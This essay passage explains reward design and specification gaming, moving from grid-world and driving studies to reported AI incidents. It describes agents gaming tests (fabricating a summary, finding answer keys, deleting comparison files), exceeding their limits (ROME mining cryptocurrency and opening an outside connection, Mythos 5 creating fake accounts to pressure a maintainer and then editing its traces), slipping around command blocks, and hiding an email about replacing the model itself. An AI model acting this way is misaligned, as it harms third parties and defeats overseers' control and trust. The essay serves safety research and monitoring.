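(0.7 + 2.1 + 7 − 3) / 14 ≈ 0.49 per step.

So the agent earns more if it never eats. In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, the food can be up to nine steps away. At that distance, the agent can eat only once before it has to walk back thirsty, and it averages −0.05.

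The table adds two other sets of numbers, in the same order as the list:

| Rewards | Stay by the water | Travel to food 3 steps away | Travel to food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| −1, 0, 1, 1 | −0.09 | 0.29 | −0.40 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (the safe answer) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If the agent becomes thirsty at random times and immediately turns back, the figures change but the best choice in each case stays the same.

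The middle row shows that a reward function can work when the food is close but fail when it is far away. The game used a new layout each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who got easy layouts might have seen nothing wrong.

Knowing about the trap didn't always help. One participant warned that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would rather "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". The same person submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state, and the agent's best policy was to stay at the water when the food was in the opposite corner.

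Later experiments with trained agents show how much one number can matter. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained on the rewards −5, 0, 3.25 and 5 stayed fed for about 32 of the 200 steps on average. Agents trained with 1.5 in place of the 0 stayed fed for about one. When 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions like these from the numbers alone, they picked the better one 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

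### Watching an agent learn

The participants in the first study could also watch their agents learn, and they tried about four reward functions each. Such trial and error is normal. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 experts had used it to design their most recent reward function.

An agent's behaviour depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward function. Booth and colleagues looked for signs of this among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had rejected a reward function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, kept agents fed for at least four more steps per game than their final choice did, averaged over the whole of training. With one algorithm, one participant's rejected reward function kept agents fed for about 28 steps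 per game, while the final choice kept them fed for 0.2.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that a reward function suits one algorithm at the expense of others. This is less serious than rewarding the wrong behaviour. The participants had to find a reward function and an algorithm that worked well together, so a reward function that failed with other algorithms could still have been a good choice for the one they chose.

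A computer experiment with 5,196 reward functions produced a more worrying result for reviewers. The researchers trained agents on all of them, changed one setting, such as how fast the agents learned, and trained agents again. The two rankings of the reward functions were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. So one agent's good behaviour in a trial is weak evidence about what its goal favours. A company that tests its warehouse goal with one AI model and later switches to another may need to test it again.

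### From the water to the warehouse

None of these mistakes led an agent to acquire resources, and an agent that sits by the water uses less of its world than its designer intended. But the study shows that trained people misjudged what a goal favours even when the goal was four numbers and the smaller grid had only 64 combinations of position, hunger and thirst. Someone reviewing the warehouse goal has far more to work out.

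Judging each step by itself could also lead people to overlook acquisitions, which often cost money now and pay off later. Suppose that a supplier costs £2 million to buy and would save the company £300,000 a year. Over ten years, the purchase would save a net £1 million. But a manager who considers only the initial cost would not expect an agent told to keep costs low to buy the supplier. Booth and colleagues did not test whether people make this mistake with acquisitions, but it has the same form as the mistake they found.

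Participants who gave the agent a bonus for not being thirsty turned a means into an end, since drinking matters in the game only because it lets the agent eat. A company would make a similar mistake if it added "and strengthen our position with suppliers" to the warehouse goal. The agent would then have a reason to gain influence over suppliers even when doing so didn't help with the stock.

### Calculating what a goal favours

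Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policies with a standard method called value iteration:

1. Give every state a value of zero.
2. For each state, work out what every possible action would earn, counting both its immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. The best of these totals becomes the state's new value.
3. Repeat the second step until the values hardly change.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest total.

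In symbols, the second step is

V(s) ← max over actions a of E[r + γV(s′)]

where V(s) is the value of state s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance events such as thirst, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

With this method, the calculation shows that the agent would sit by the water, even if the person who wrote the reward function would never have thought of that. But the computer has to go through every state, which is easy with 64 states and infeasible for a car in traffic.

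For larger problems, reviewers can calculate the total reward for a few outcomes and check whether better outcomes score higher. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this with nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

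They also worked out how much danger each reward function would accept. If p is the chance of finishing a trip safely, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

p × (reward for success) + (1 − p) × (reward for a crash) = reward for staying parked.

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, success earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the chance of success, p, is 5/6. The car should therefore set out even if it will crash on almost one trip in six, although the penalty looks severe. None of the nine published reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

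These comparisons were two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues proposed. Another is to look for missing attributes, which the reward function doesn't count. To apply the checks to the warehouse goal, a manager could compare two imagined years with equally full shelves. In one of them, the agent takes over another team's computing budget and spends slightly less on stock. That year scores higher on the goal even though the manager doesn't prefer it, which reveals the fault, but only if someone thinks to imagine that year.

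### Letting a computer choose the test

A computer can help with that too. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a designer writes a reward function that works in a few traffic scenes. The program treats it as a clue to what the designer wants and considers many other reward functions consistent with it. It then looks for a new scene that would best tell them apart. The designer sees how the car would behave there and changes the reward function if necessary. Then the process repeats.

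He and Dragan tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts' reward functions led to fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the road, with this method than when the program chose scenes at random or picked the most crowded ones. Some of the scenes that exposed failures looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with just two other vehicles, a scene that a person looking for problems might well have skipped.

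But the program could only vary where it placed the other vehicles and obstacles. He and Dragan warn that if the real world differs drastically from the scenes the program searched, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tried to protect against situations the designer never considered. Their robot also treats the reward function as a clue. It assumes that the designer chose numbers that would produce good behaviour in the world the designer had in mind:

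P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that world)

A higher β means that the robot assumes the designer is better at writing reward functions.

In their example, a designer pictures a world of grass and dirt paths and writes a reward function with no penalty for lava, which the robot later comes across. A reward function with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in a world without lava, so the robot can't tell which one the designer meant. It plans cautiously and goes around. The robot avoided lava even when the designer had not given it a way to identify lava.

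A purchasing agent designed like this might infer that the manager was thinking only about ordering goods, and check before buying a supplier. It would do so only if some of the reward functions it considers possible count such a purchase as bad. Someone still has to choose which reward functions it considers, although they may not need to name every hazard.

### Scores for people, and language models as authors

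More recent work has looked for help that people can use while they write. Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 study tested a score that compares a reward function with an expert's judgment. The expert ranks several recorded games from best to worst. For each pair of games, the program checks whether the reward function puts them in the same order. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

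The score runs from −1 to 1. When the 11 practitioners could see it, they chose the better reward function 93 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent without it. The researchers had created the "expert" ranking from the true aim of the game, so it was more reliable than most real experts' rankings would be.

A second study tested the score on a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked another 11 practitioners to set eight numbers for a simulated Moon lander. Six of them saw the score and five did not. Agents trained on the first group's reward functions landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the second group's. The groups were very small. The work was also still slow, as people adjusted their numbers an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

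Language models can write reward functions too, but a detailed description of the aim doesn't always help them much. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, asked Google's Gemini 3 to write one for giving insulin to diabetes patients, where the true aim was to minimise health risks. On the same scale from −1 to 1, its reward functions scored 0.16 with no description of the aim and 0.21 with an extremely detailed one. The researchers then had the model choose between pairs of imagined outcomes and calculated the reward function from its choices, which raised the score to 0.84. This method did better in most, but not all, of their tests. Like the practitioners, the model seems to have been better at judging whole outcomes than at putting numbers on their parts.

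Other systems have language models repeatedly write reward functions, train agents on them and revise them. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), agents trained this way can score highly by behaving harmfully. One simulated robot did well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

An expert's ranking can only reveal a problem that appears in at least one of the recorded games. If the agent never acquires anything in those games, a reward function that favours acquisition could still get a perfect score.

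### The limit set by the model

Exact calculation has the same weakness. In Hungry Thirsty, the agent can only move in four directions, eat and drink. It can't buy the water, lock up the food or persuade anyone to bring it food. No calculation in that world could show that a goal favours acquiring resources, because the agent has no way to acquire any.

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the problem with an argument about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon and is sure it will get there. Bob replies that the Moon will have moved by then. A model in which the Moon stands still can't show which of them is right, however precise its calculations. A useful model can be wrong about many things, but it has to include the Moon's movement.

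Similarly, if the agent in a model of the warehouse can only order goods or wait, the optimal policy will be an ordering schedule, and the manager might take this as proof that the goal is safe. If the manager adds "buy a supplier" to the list of actions, the calculation can show whether the purchase pays off, but by then the manager has already thought of the hazard. To find acquisitions that nobody has listed, the model would need to describe the world in enough detail for them to arise from simpler actions, such as sending emails and making payments.

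The model would also have to treat safeguards as part of the world it describes. Kovarik and colleagues describe a team that draws a chalk circle around a powerful robot and tells it to stay inside. In a model that treats the circle as an unbreakable rule, the robot never leaves, but a real robot could rub out the chalk, build a helper outside the circle or persuade somebody to change the order. Similarly, a model might treat a company's £10,000 spending limit as the most the agent can ever spend, even though the agent could email the finance department and persuade it to raise the limit.

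Each of these details makes the model harder to solve. Experiments can't easily take the place of a model when the question is human extinction, because they may require building the systems that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that existing scientific methods could fail to detect the danger, if there is one. They are more hopeful about splitting the question into smaller parts that simpler models could handle. They also note that a model too complicated for proofs can still be useful for experiments.

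Such an experiment would be cheap and fairly safe to run on a purchasing agent. The company could build a mock finance department that answers emails, give the agent a spending limit, and see whether it asks for a higher one.

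## The catalogue of gamed objectives

Researchers have been running experiments like the one with the mock finance department for decades, mostly unintentionally. They give a program an objective, and it behaves in a way they didn't expect. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is when a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what the people who wrote the objective intended.

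Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind started the best-known public list of examples. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, April 2020) put its length at around 60. It has grown slowly since. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, and one from September 2025, misleadingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69. Krakovna's own figure, in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, is "over 70". The newest entries in the 2025 copy date from 2023, including one about an image generator that drew the words "five tigers" instead of tigers. Most of the list covers small systems in games and simulations, and more recent cases have to come from elsewhere.

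*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier collection. In digital evolution, a computer produces many variants of a design, scores them with a formula called a fitness function, makes altered copies of the best ones, and then repeats the process. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in the field for stories of being surprised, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The two collections overlap, since 14 of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy credit Lehman and colleagues.

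### Four cases

In 2008, Peter Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. As expected, most of the results were about 15 cm tall and could jump about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would earn nothing. Some of the next creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each was a heavy head on a long pole. Instead of jumping, it kicked its foot off the ground and fell on its head, which swung the foot high into the air.

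The second case comes from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by digital evolution. In one experiment, the objective was to make a program's output match the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores. The researchers found this odd, so they read the programs and discovered that they were still broken. One variant had deleted the text files, which left the test with nothing to compare, so that variant and all the others received perfect scores. Someone reviewing the objective "match the correct output" has little reason to ask whether a program can delete the files.

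*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a more recent case, which the researchers set up deliberately. A language model gets a command line and a set of tasks, each described in its own file, and must save its answers in another file. It knows that a program will check only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. One task is to summarise an article, but the file is empty. An honest worker would report the problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, noticed the empty file, read the code that would grade it, and made up a summary. Because the researchers planted the fault themselves, the case shows what a model does with a loophole but not whether anyone would have foreseen it.

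*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the fourth case, which was not planted. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions that a model should answer by searching the web. In some runs, the model worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key online instead. Anthropic analysed the runs and found two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

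### Loopholes and acquisitions

Krcah's creatures and the invented summary exploited gaps in the scoring. The search for the answer key did too, but it also involved obtaining something the task did not supply. How often do the systems on the older list acquire things?

Only one of the 69 entries is explicitly about resource acquisition or expansion. That entry, "Power-seeking", reports that larger language models, and models trained on human feedback, more often give answers expressing willingness to pursue dangerous subgoals such as gaining power, though none of them gained power in the experiment.

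A generous count, which includes anything extra that helped a system towards its objective, finds 14 more:

| What the system gained | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More time or lives in a game | 3 | Pausing Tetris for ever to avoid losing |
| Energy or food in a simulation | 5 | Clapping body parts together to trigger a bug that supplied free energy |
| Objects, weapons or abilities | 4 | Hitting a box so that it forced open a gripper the researchers had disabled |
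| Signals or data from outside the task | 2 | A circuit that was supposed to produce a rhythm and picked one up from nearby computers |

Most of the other 54 exploit loopholes in the wording, the scoring or the simulated physics. For example, a robot arm rewarded for the height of a red block's underside turned the block over. A few fit neither heading. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for instance, threatened one user and tried to convince another that a date in the past was in the future. These were attempts at influence, but it is hard to see how they served any objective.

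Someone else could easily sort the list differently. Several of the 14 are also loopholes, since the free energy came from a bug and a player that pauses Tetris hardly acquires anything. Only the last two, the circuit and an image classifier that guessed labels from where the pictures were stored on a hard drive, used something helpful from outside their task. No system in the 69 entries gained money or computing power.

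One of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected does involve programs taking computing power. In 1990, Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of small programs that copied themselves, with errors, inside a computer. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. The first time it ran without crashing, it produced parasites, which copied themselves using their neighbours' code. It later produced "hyper-parasites", which took over the parasites' processor time, and cheaters, which took it from programs that cooperated. Tierra had no fitness function, so this behaviour didn't come from a flawed objective. Programs that took processor time spread because it was within reach and helped them make copies.

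### Little to acquire

In most of the listed experiments, the agent had no resource like processor time to take. The four simulations in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) are more realistic than most, but their agents' choices were still narrow. One agent set the acceleration of some cars, another could raise, lower or keep the level of COVID restrictions, a third chose among 18 moves in an Atari game, and the last decided how much insulin to give a patient. Like the agent in Hungry Thirsty, none of them could have bought a supplier, whatever its objective. The fact that few agents in the list acquired resources therefore doesn't show that such goals would be safe to give to an agent with a bank account.

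The insulin agent comes closest to a hazard of this kind. Its stated objective was to reduce a patient's health risk, and it did not include the cost of treatment. Larger models reduced the risk further than smaller ones but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency visit at $1,350, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger model's treatment still cost more overall. This resembles the paperclip machine's use of sensors on a small scale, although some patients would gladly pay for the lower risk.

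Krakovna and colleagues point to another limit of closed environments. People who write an objective commonly assume that the agent can't change it. That holds in a sealed simulation but not in the world, where the objective is stored on a computer or in somebody's head. In their example, a navigation system meant to satisfy its users could either give good directions or nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both would earn a high score, but the second is a way of gaining influence over people. A traffic simulation couldn't show this unless it also simulated the users' minds.

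Recent cases involve agents with a command line and an internet connection, which give them access to more resources than earlier systems had. According to Rogero, when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked some of the commands that their agents used on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agents tried other commands to get round the block. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as known answers that Claude had found instead of working out. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into other organisations' systems, apparently to cheat on tests the models were taking.

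Human programmers look up known fixes every day, so the 63 per cent includes a lot of behaviour that would be fine outside an exam. The agents in all of these cases were also seeking answers, not money or computing power. But gaining access is a large part of these cases, whereas it is rare in the older list. One would expect this difference if the older systems had failed to acquire things mainly because they lacked the opportunity.

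Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, one of which tests for similar behavior without any hacking. A model sorts a user's emails into those worth reading and those to ignore, and one email recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model itself. In a control version, the email recommends replacing a different assistant. The setting measures gaming by how much more often the model hides the first email than the second. A model that does this avoids replacement by controlling what its user knows. The highest average rates of gaming were in three other settings: a coding task, a multiple-choice test and a sales job.

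### The same goal with a stronger agent

Pan and colleagues tested how agents behave under a faulty objective as they become more capable. They wrote nine flawed reward functions, trained agents of different sizes on them, and scored the agents' behaviour with a second reward function that represented what the designers intended. Depending on the simulation, the largest agents had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

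For five of the nine, the true score fell as the agents grew. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly at a certain size, when the agents switched to a different way of behaving. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions.

The clearest example involves a car joining a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys and used average speed as a stand-in. Small models let the car merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, which raised the average speed. Suppose, for illustration, that nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten average 25 metres per second. If it stops, the nine continue at 30 and the tenth does 0, so the average is 27 even though the tenth driver never finishes the journey.

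A reviewer who tested this objective with a small model would have seen the car merge politely and approved the objective. The two scores usually rose and fell together, even in most of the cases that went wrong, so close agreement in early tests did little to rule out later failure. Krakovna and colleagues had expected something like this, because a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

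How bad the results look, though, depends on the designers' second reward function. In the COVID simulation, the larger model brought in restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness are politically damaging, but many public health officials would welcome that outcome.

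Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing each one's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. They measured how often a detector ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one; random guessing would score 50 per cent. The best results were close to 90 per cent, but each of the three detectors they reported fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

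Later work on language models supports part of this account. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason at length. Gaming became more common in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in coding tasks and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. Before this training, some of the models also could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. It remains unclear whether gaming rises suddenly or gradually during training.

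Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning led to less gaming.

Comparisons between different models are less consistent still. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each study found an exception in one company's models. A third study found the opposite. A better model may have less need to cheat on a task it can do. One study Rogero describes found that models that behaved well on standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions, so the threshold may depend on how hard the task is for the agent as well as how capable the agent is.

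*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can work out beforehand the point at which optimising a stated goal becomes harmful. There is always some gap between what developers want and what they write down. Some gaps stay harmless however hard a system optimises, and others become harmful past a certain point, but nobody can tell which kind a gap is without a mathematical description of it. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. Its argument is about what anyone can guarantee in general, so a company can still try its warehouse goal on the strongest agent available, in a test environment, before handing over the company card.

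### A record of surprises

These collections can't show how often reviewers miss a hazard, because they include only objectives that went wrong and surprised somebody. If a designer spots a fault and fixes it in advance, there is nothing to report. Suppose the 69 entries were all the faults that designers had missed. The list would be the same whether they had foreseen and fixed another 900, and so missed about 7 per cent, or only 31, and so missed 69 per cent.

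The 69 are certainly not all the misses. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers rarely publish such stories because surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, the bug usually has nothing to do with the research question, and papers conventionally report only the experiments that finally worked. Entertaining failures, such as a somersaulting tower, are probably more likely to be retold than dull ones, such as an agent using slightly more computing time than it needs, which people may not even notice. Estimating the total from the overlap between the two lists wouldn't help either, because Krakovna's list took many of its entries from Lehman and colleagues.

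Newer benchmarks do record the total number of attempts, so they can give a rate of gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives agents programming problems in which cheating is easy, and detects cheating with hidden tests, a second model as judge and a check for edited test files. The resulting rate is useful for choosing a model, but it can't show how often reviewers overlook loopholes, because the researchers chose the loopholes themselves.

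It is also unclear whether anyone reviewed the listed objectives carefully. A researcher breeding jumping creatures loses only an afternoon if the score is wrong, so running the program may be quicker than checking the score first. Lehman and colleagues describe repeatedly correcting the fitness function as a normal part of the work. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event predictable once it has happened. Someone who has read about the falling tower can easily believe they would have thought of it.

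The most informative entries are those in which the designer was surprised twice. After the first surprise, the designer knew the objective had a fault, studied it and rewrote it, so a second failure is good evidence that someone was looking for faults and still missed one. Krcah's second score is one example. Another comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria's system tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady at first, then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. Ofria then made the test conditions match the organisms' normal environment, but they evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some still passed the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each family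 line and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

In these repeated failures, the designers had closed the gap they knew about and were looking for others like it. Much the same happened to physicists who worked with William Punch on a program to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms in the same place, which the physicists' model allowed even though it broke the laws of physics. The physicists corrected the model, the program found an arrangement that broke a different law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

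## The coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

No system in Krakovna's list gained money or computing power, but a coding agent called ROME has since done so. During training, it took over graphics processors and used them to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by running heavy calculations. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME and described the incident in about a page of *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report.

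The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning. ROME attempted software tasks in sandboxes, sealed-off environments where it could run commands, and earned a reward only if its solution passed every test. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. The violations included attempts to probe the company's internal network and some traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

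The team at first treated this as an ordinary security problem, possibly caused by an intruder or by misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed ROME starting the steps that led to it.

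The mining took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs. ROME had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This kind of connection can give an outsider remote access despite the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. ROME had not been told to do either in any of its tasks.

The team does not quote the logs or report how many episodes there were, how much ROME mined or who would have received the coins. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded when Axios asked for comment for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* in March 2026. Outsiders therefore have to infer why ROME did it.

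### What the team had checked

The team had reviewed its tasks extensively. After one AI agent built a task, another ran a known solution to confirm the task was possible. A separate language model then checked whether the tests covered all the requirements and whether a solution could pass them without doing the real job. The team also hid the test files from ROME until scoring. Of about 60,000 candidate tasks, the team kept roughly 2,000 of moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning.

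These checks were meant to catch wrong answers and gamed tests, which make up much of the older lists of specification gaming. The team applied similar filters to the recordings of agents at work that it used as training data. Human experts inspected a sample of these recordings for safety, coherence, efficiency and readability. Apart from the experts' safety review, the checks mostly didn't cover what an agent might do with the machines it was running on.

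The people who built the sandboxes had thought more about this danger. *Let It Flow* describes limits on each sandbox's resources and network access, partly to contain "misbehaving or compromised agents". The report came out after the incident, so some of these limits may have been added later. But the team suspected that its rules for outgoing traffic were set wrongly, so it almost certainly had some rules at the time. It had probably considered the danger and relied on a barrier that failed.

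### Was the mining a means to anything?

The team calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects". The phrase is confusing because a side effect is not normally a means to anything. The team also writes that the tasks required neither action.

The mining could still have been instrumental, because an action can be useful without being required, as buying a supplier may be for the warehouse agent. That would be true only if the mining made ROME more likely to pass its tests.

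It is hard to see how mining cryptocurrency could have helped ROME score higher. ROME would have had to spend the coins on something useful, such as extra computing, before its attempt at the task ended. The stage of training in which agents attempt their tasks can last hundreds of seconds. If a processor earned a dollar a day from mining, it would earn about a third of a cent in five minutes. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to achieve a high score, but nothing in the ROME team's account supports this.

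The outside connection and the probing of the internal network are easier than the mining to explain as ways of completing the assigned task. An agent stuck on a task might look elsewhere for software or an answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it searched for an answer key. But the team offers no evidence that ROME was doing this.

Another explanation is that ROME was trying things without any purpose, and training accidentally encouraged some of them. The team's training method builds on REINFORCE, an algorithm that changes the model in proportion to

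R(τ) × ∇ log π(τ)

where τ is the record of one attempt, R(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability that the model produces that record. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change that would raise this probability fastest. So when an attempt succeeds, REINFORCE makes everything in it more likely, including steps that contributed nothing. The team's own version divides each attempt into chunks that usually end with the use of a tool, and gives more credit to chunks closer to the outcome. This should help, but it can't reliably separate useful steps from useless ones.

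Suppose ROME passes 40 per cent of its attempts whether or not it mines. Over thousands of attempts, training would not favour mining, because mining would appear in failed attempts as often as other actions do. But if ROME had mined in only five attempts, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that at least four of them passed by luck, and training could then encourage mining. That would fit the irregular pattern of alerts. However, it doesn't explain how ROME first came to mine, since random commands are very unlikely to set up a working cryptocurrency miner.

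ROME could have learned how to mine cryptocurrency from its training text. The team trained it on code from about a million GitHub projects and also collected examples of system administration from developer forums. Live Science suggests that the training data may have included automated mining, but notes that the trigger remains unclear. If ROME occasionally did something pointless with a command line, it would probably do something that people often do with one.

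The mining may also have a more ordinary explanation. The team drew its tasks from more than 20,000 software projects, and one of them might have contained a hidden mining program that ROME ran while doing its work. The team knows of this danger, since it later planted malicious files in practice tasks to train ROME to avoid them. It also writes that ROME started the relevant steps "proactively", which counts against this explanation, but that description could also fit ROME installing an infected package.

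ROME most likely mined cryptocurrency out of a habit it learned from text, which training may have strengthened by chance. The team could test this by checking its logs for two patterns. If mining helped ROME pass its tasks, attempts with mining should have passed more often than similar attempts without it. If the habit came from text, the model should sometimes have tried to mine before reinforcement learning began. Until someone publishes such a comparison, ROME is good evidence that an agent can take resources nobody expected it to take, but weak evidence that it took them because they helped it reach its goal.

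### Fake accounts for a real purpose

A test in July 2026 gives stronger evidence of resource acquisition as a means to a goal. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see how much the models could do, the testers left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

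UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, reports 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake accounts to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

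The link from means to end is fairly clear here. The agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target may install. Getting code into the project could offer a way into the network, and influence over the maintainer was useful because the maintainer decided what code went in. UK AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task.

This behavior should be interpreted with caution, because the point of the exercise was to attack things. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although it behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 had also described the people it was targeting as simulated characters.

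Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that last point for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Yet when they asked Mythos 5 about the same situation directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

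Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers found was a reason to continue. They think the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task, but acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

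They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 0 to 8 per cent. When Mythos 5 didn't try, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

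### Alarms that nobody built for AI

In both incidents, general network security detected the problem. At Alibaba, the firewall flagged the suspicious traffic. At UK AISI, security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff who ran the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped all the runs within an hour.

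An alarm like this can catch an instrumental hazard that every reviewer missed, because it depends on what the agent uses, not on whether anyone predicted why or how the agent explains itself. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's own monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

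Searching the records afterwards is slower. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of tests. The search missed a group of records that included the fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A simple alert for any outgoing connection might have revealed the mistake on the first day.

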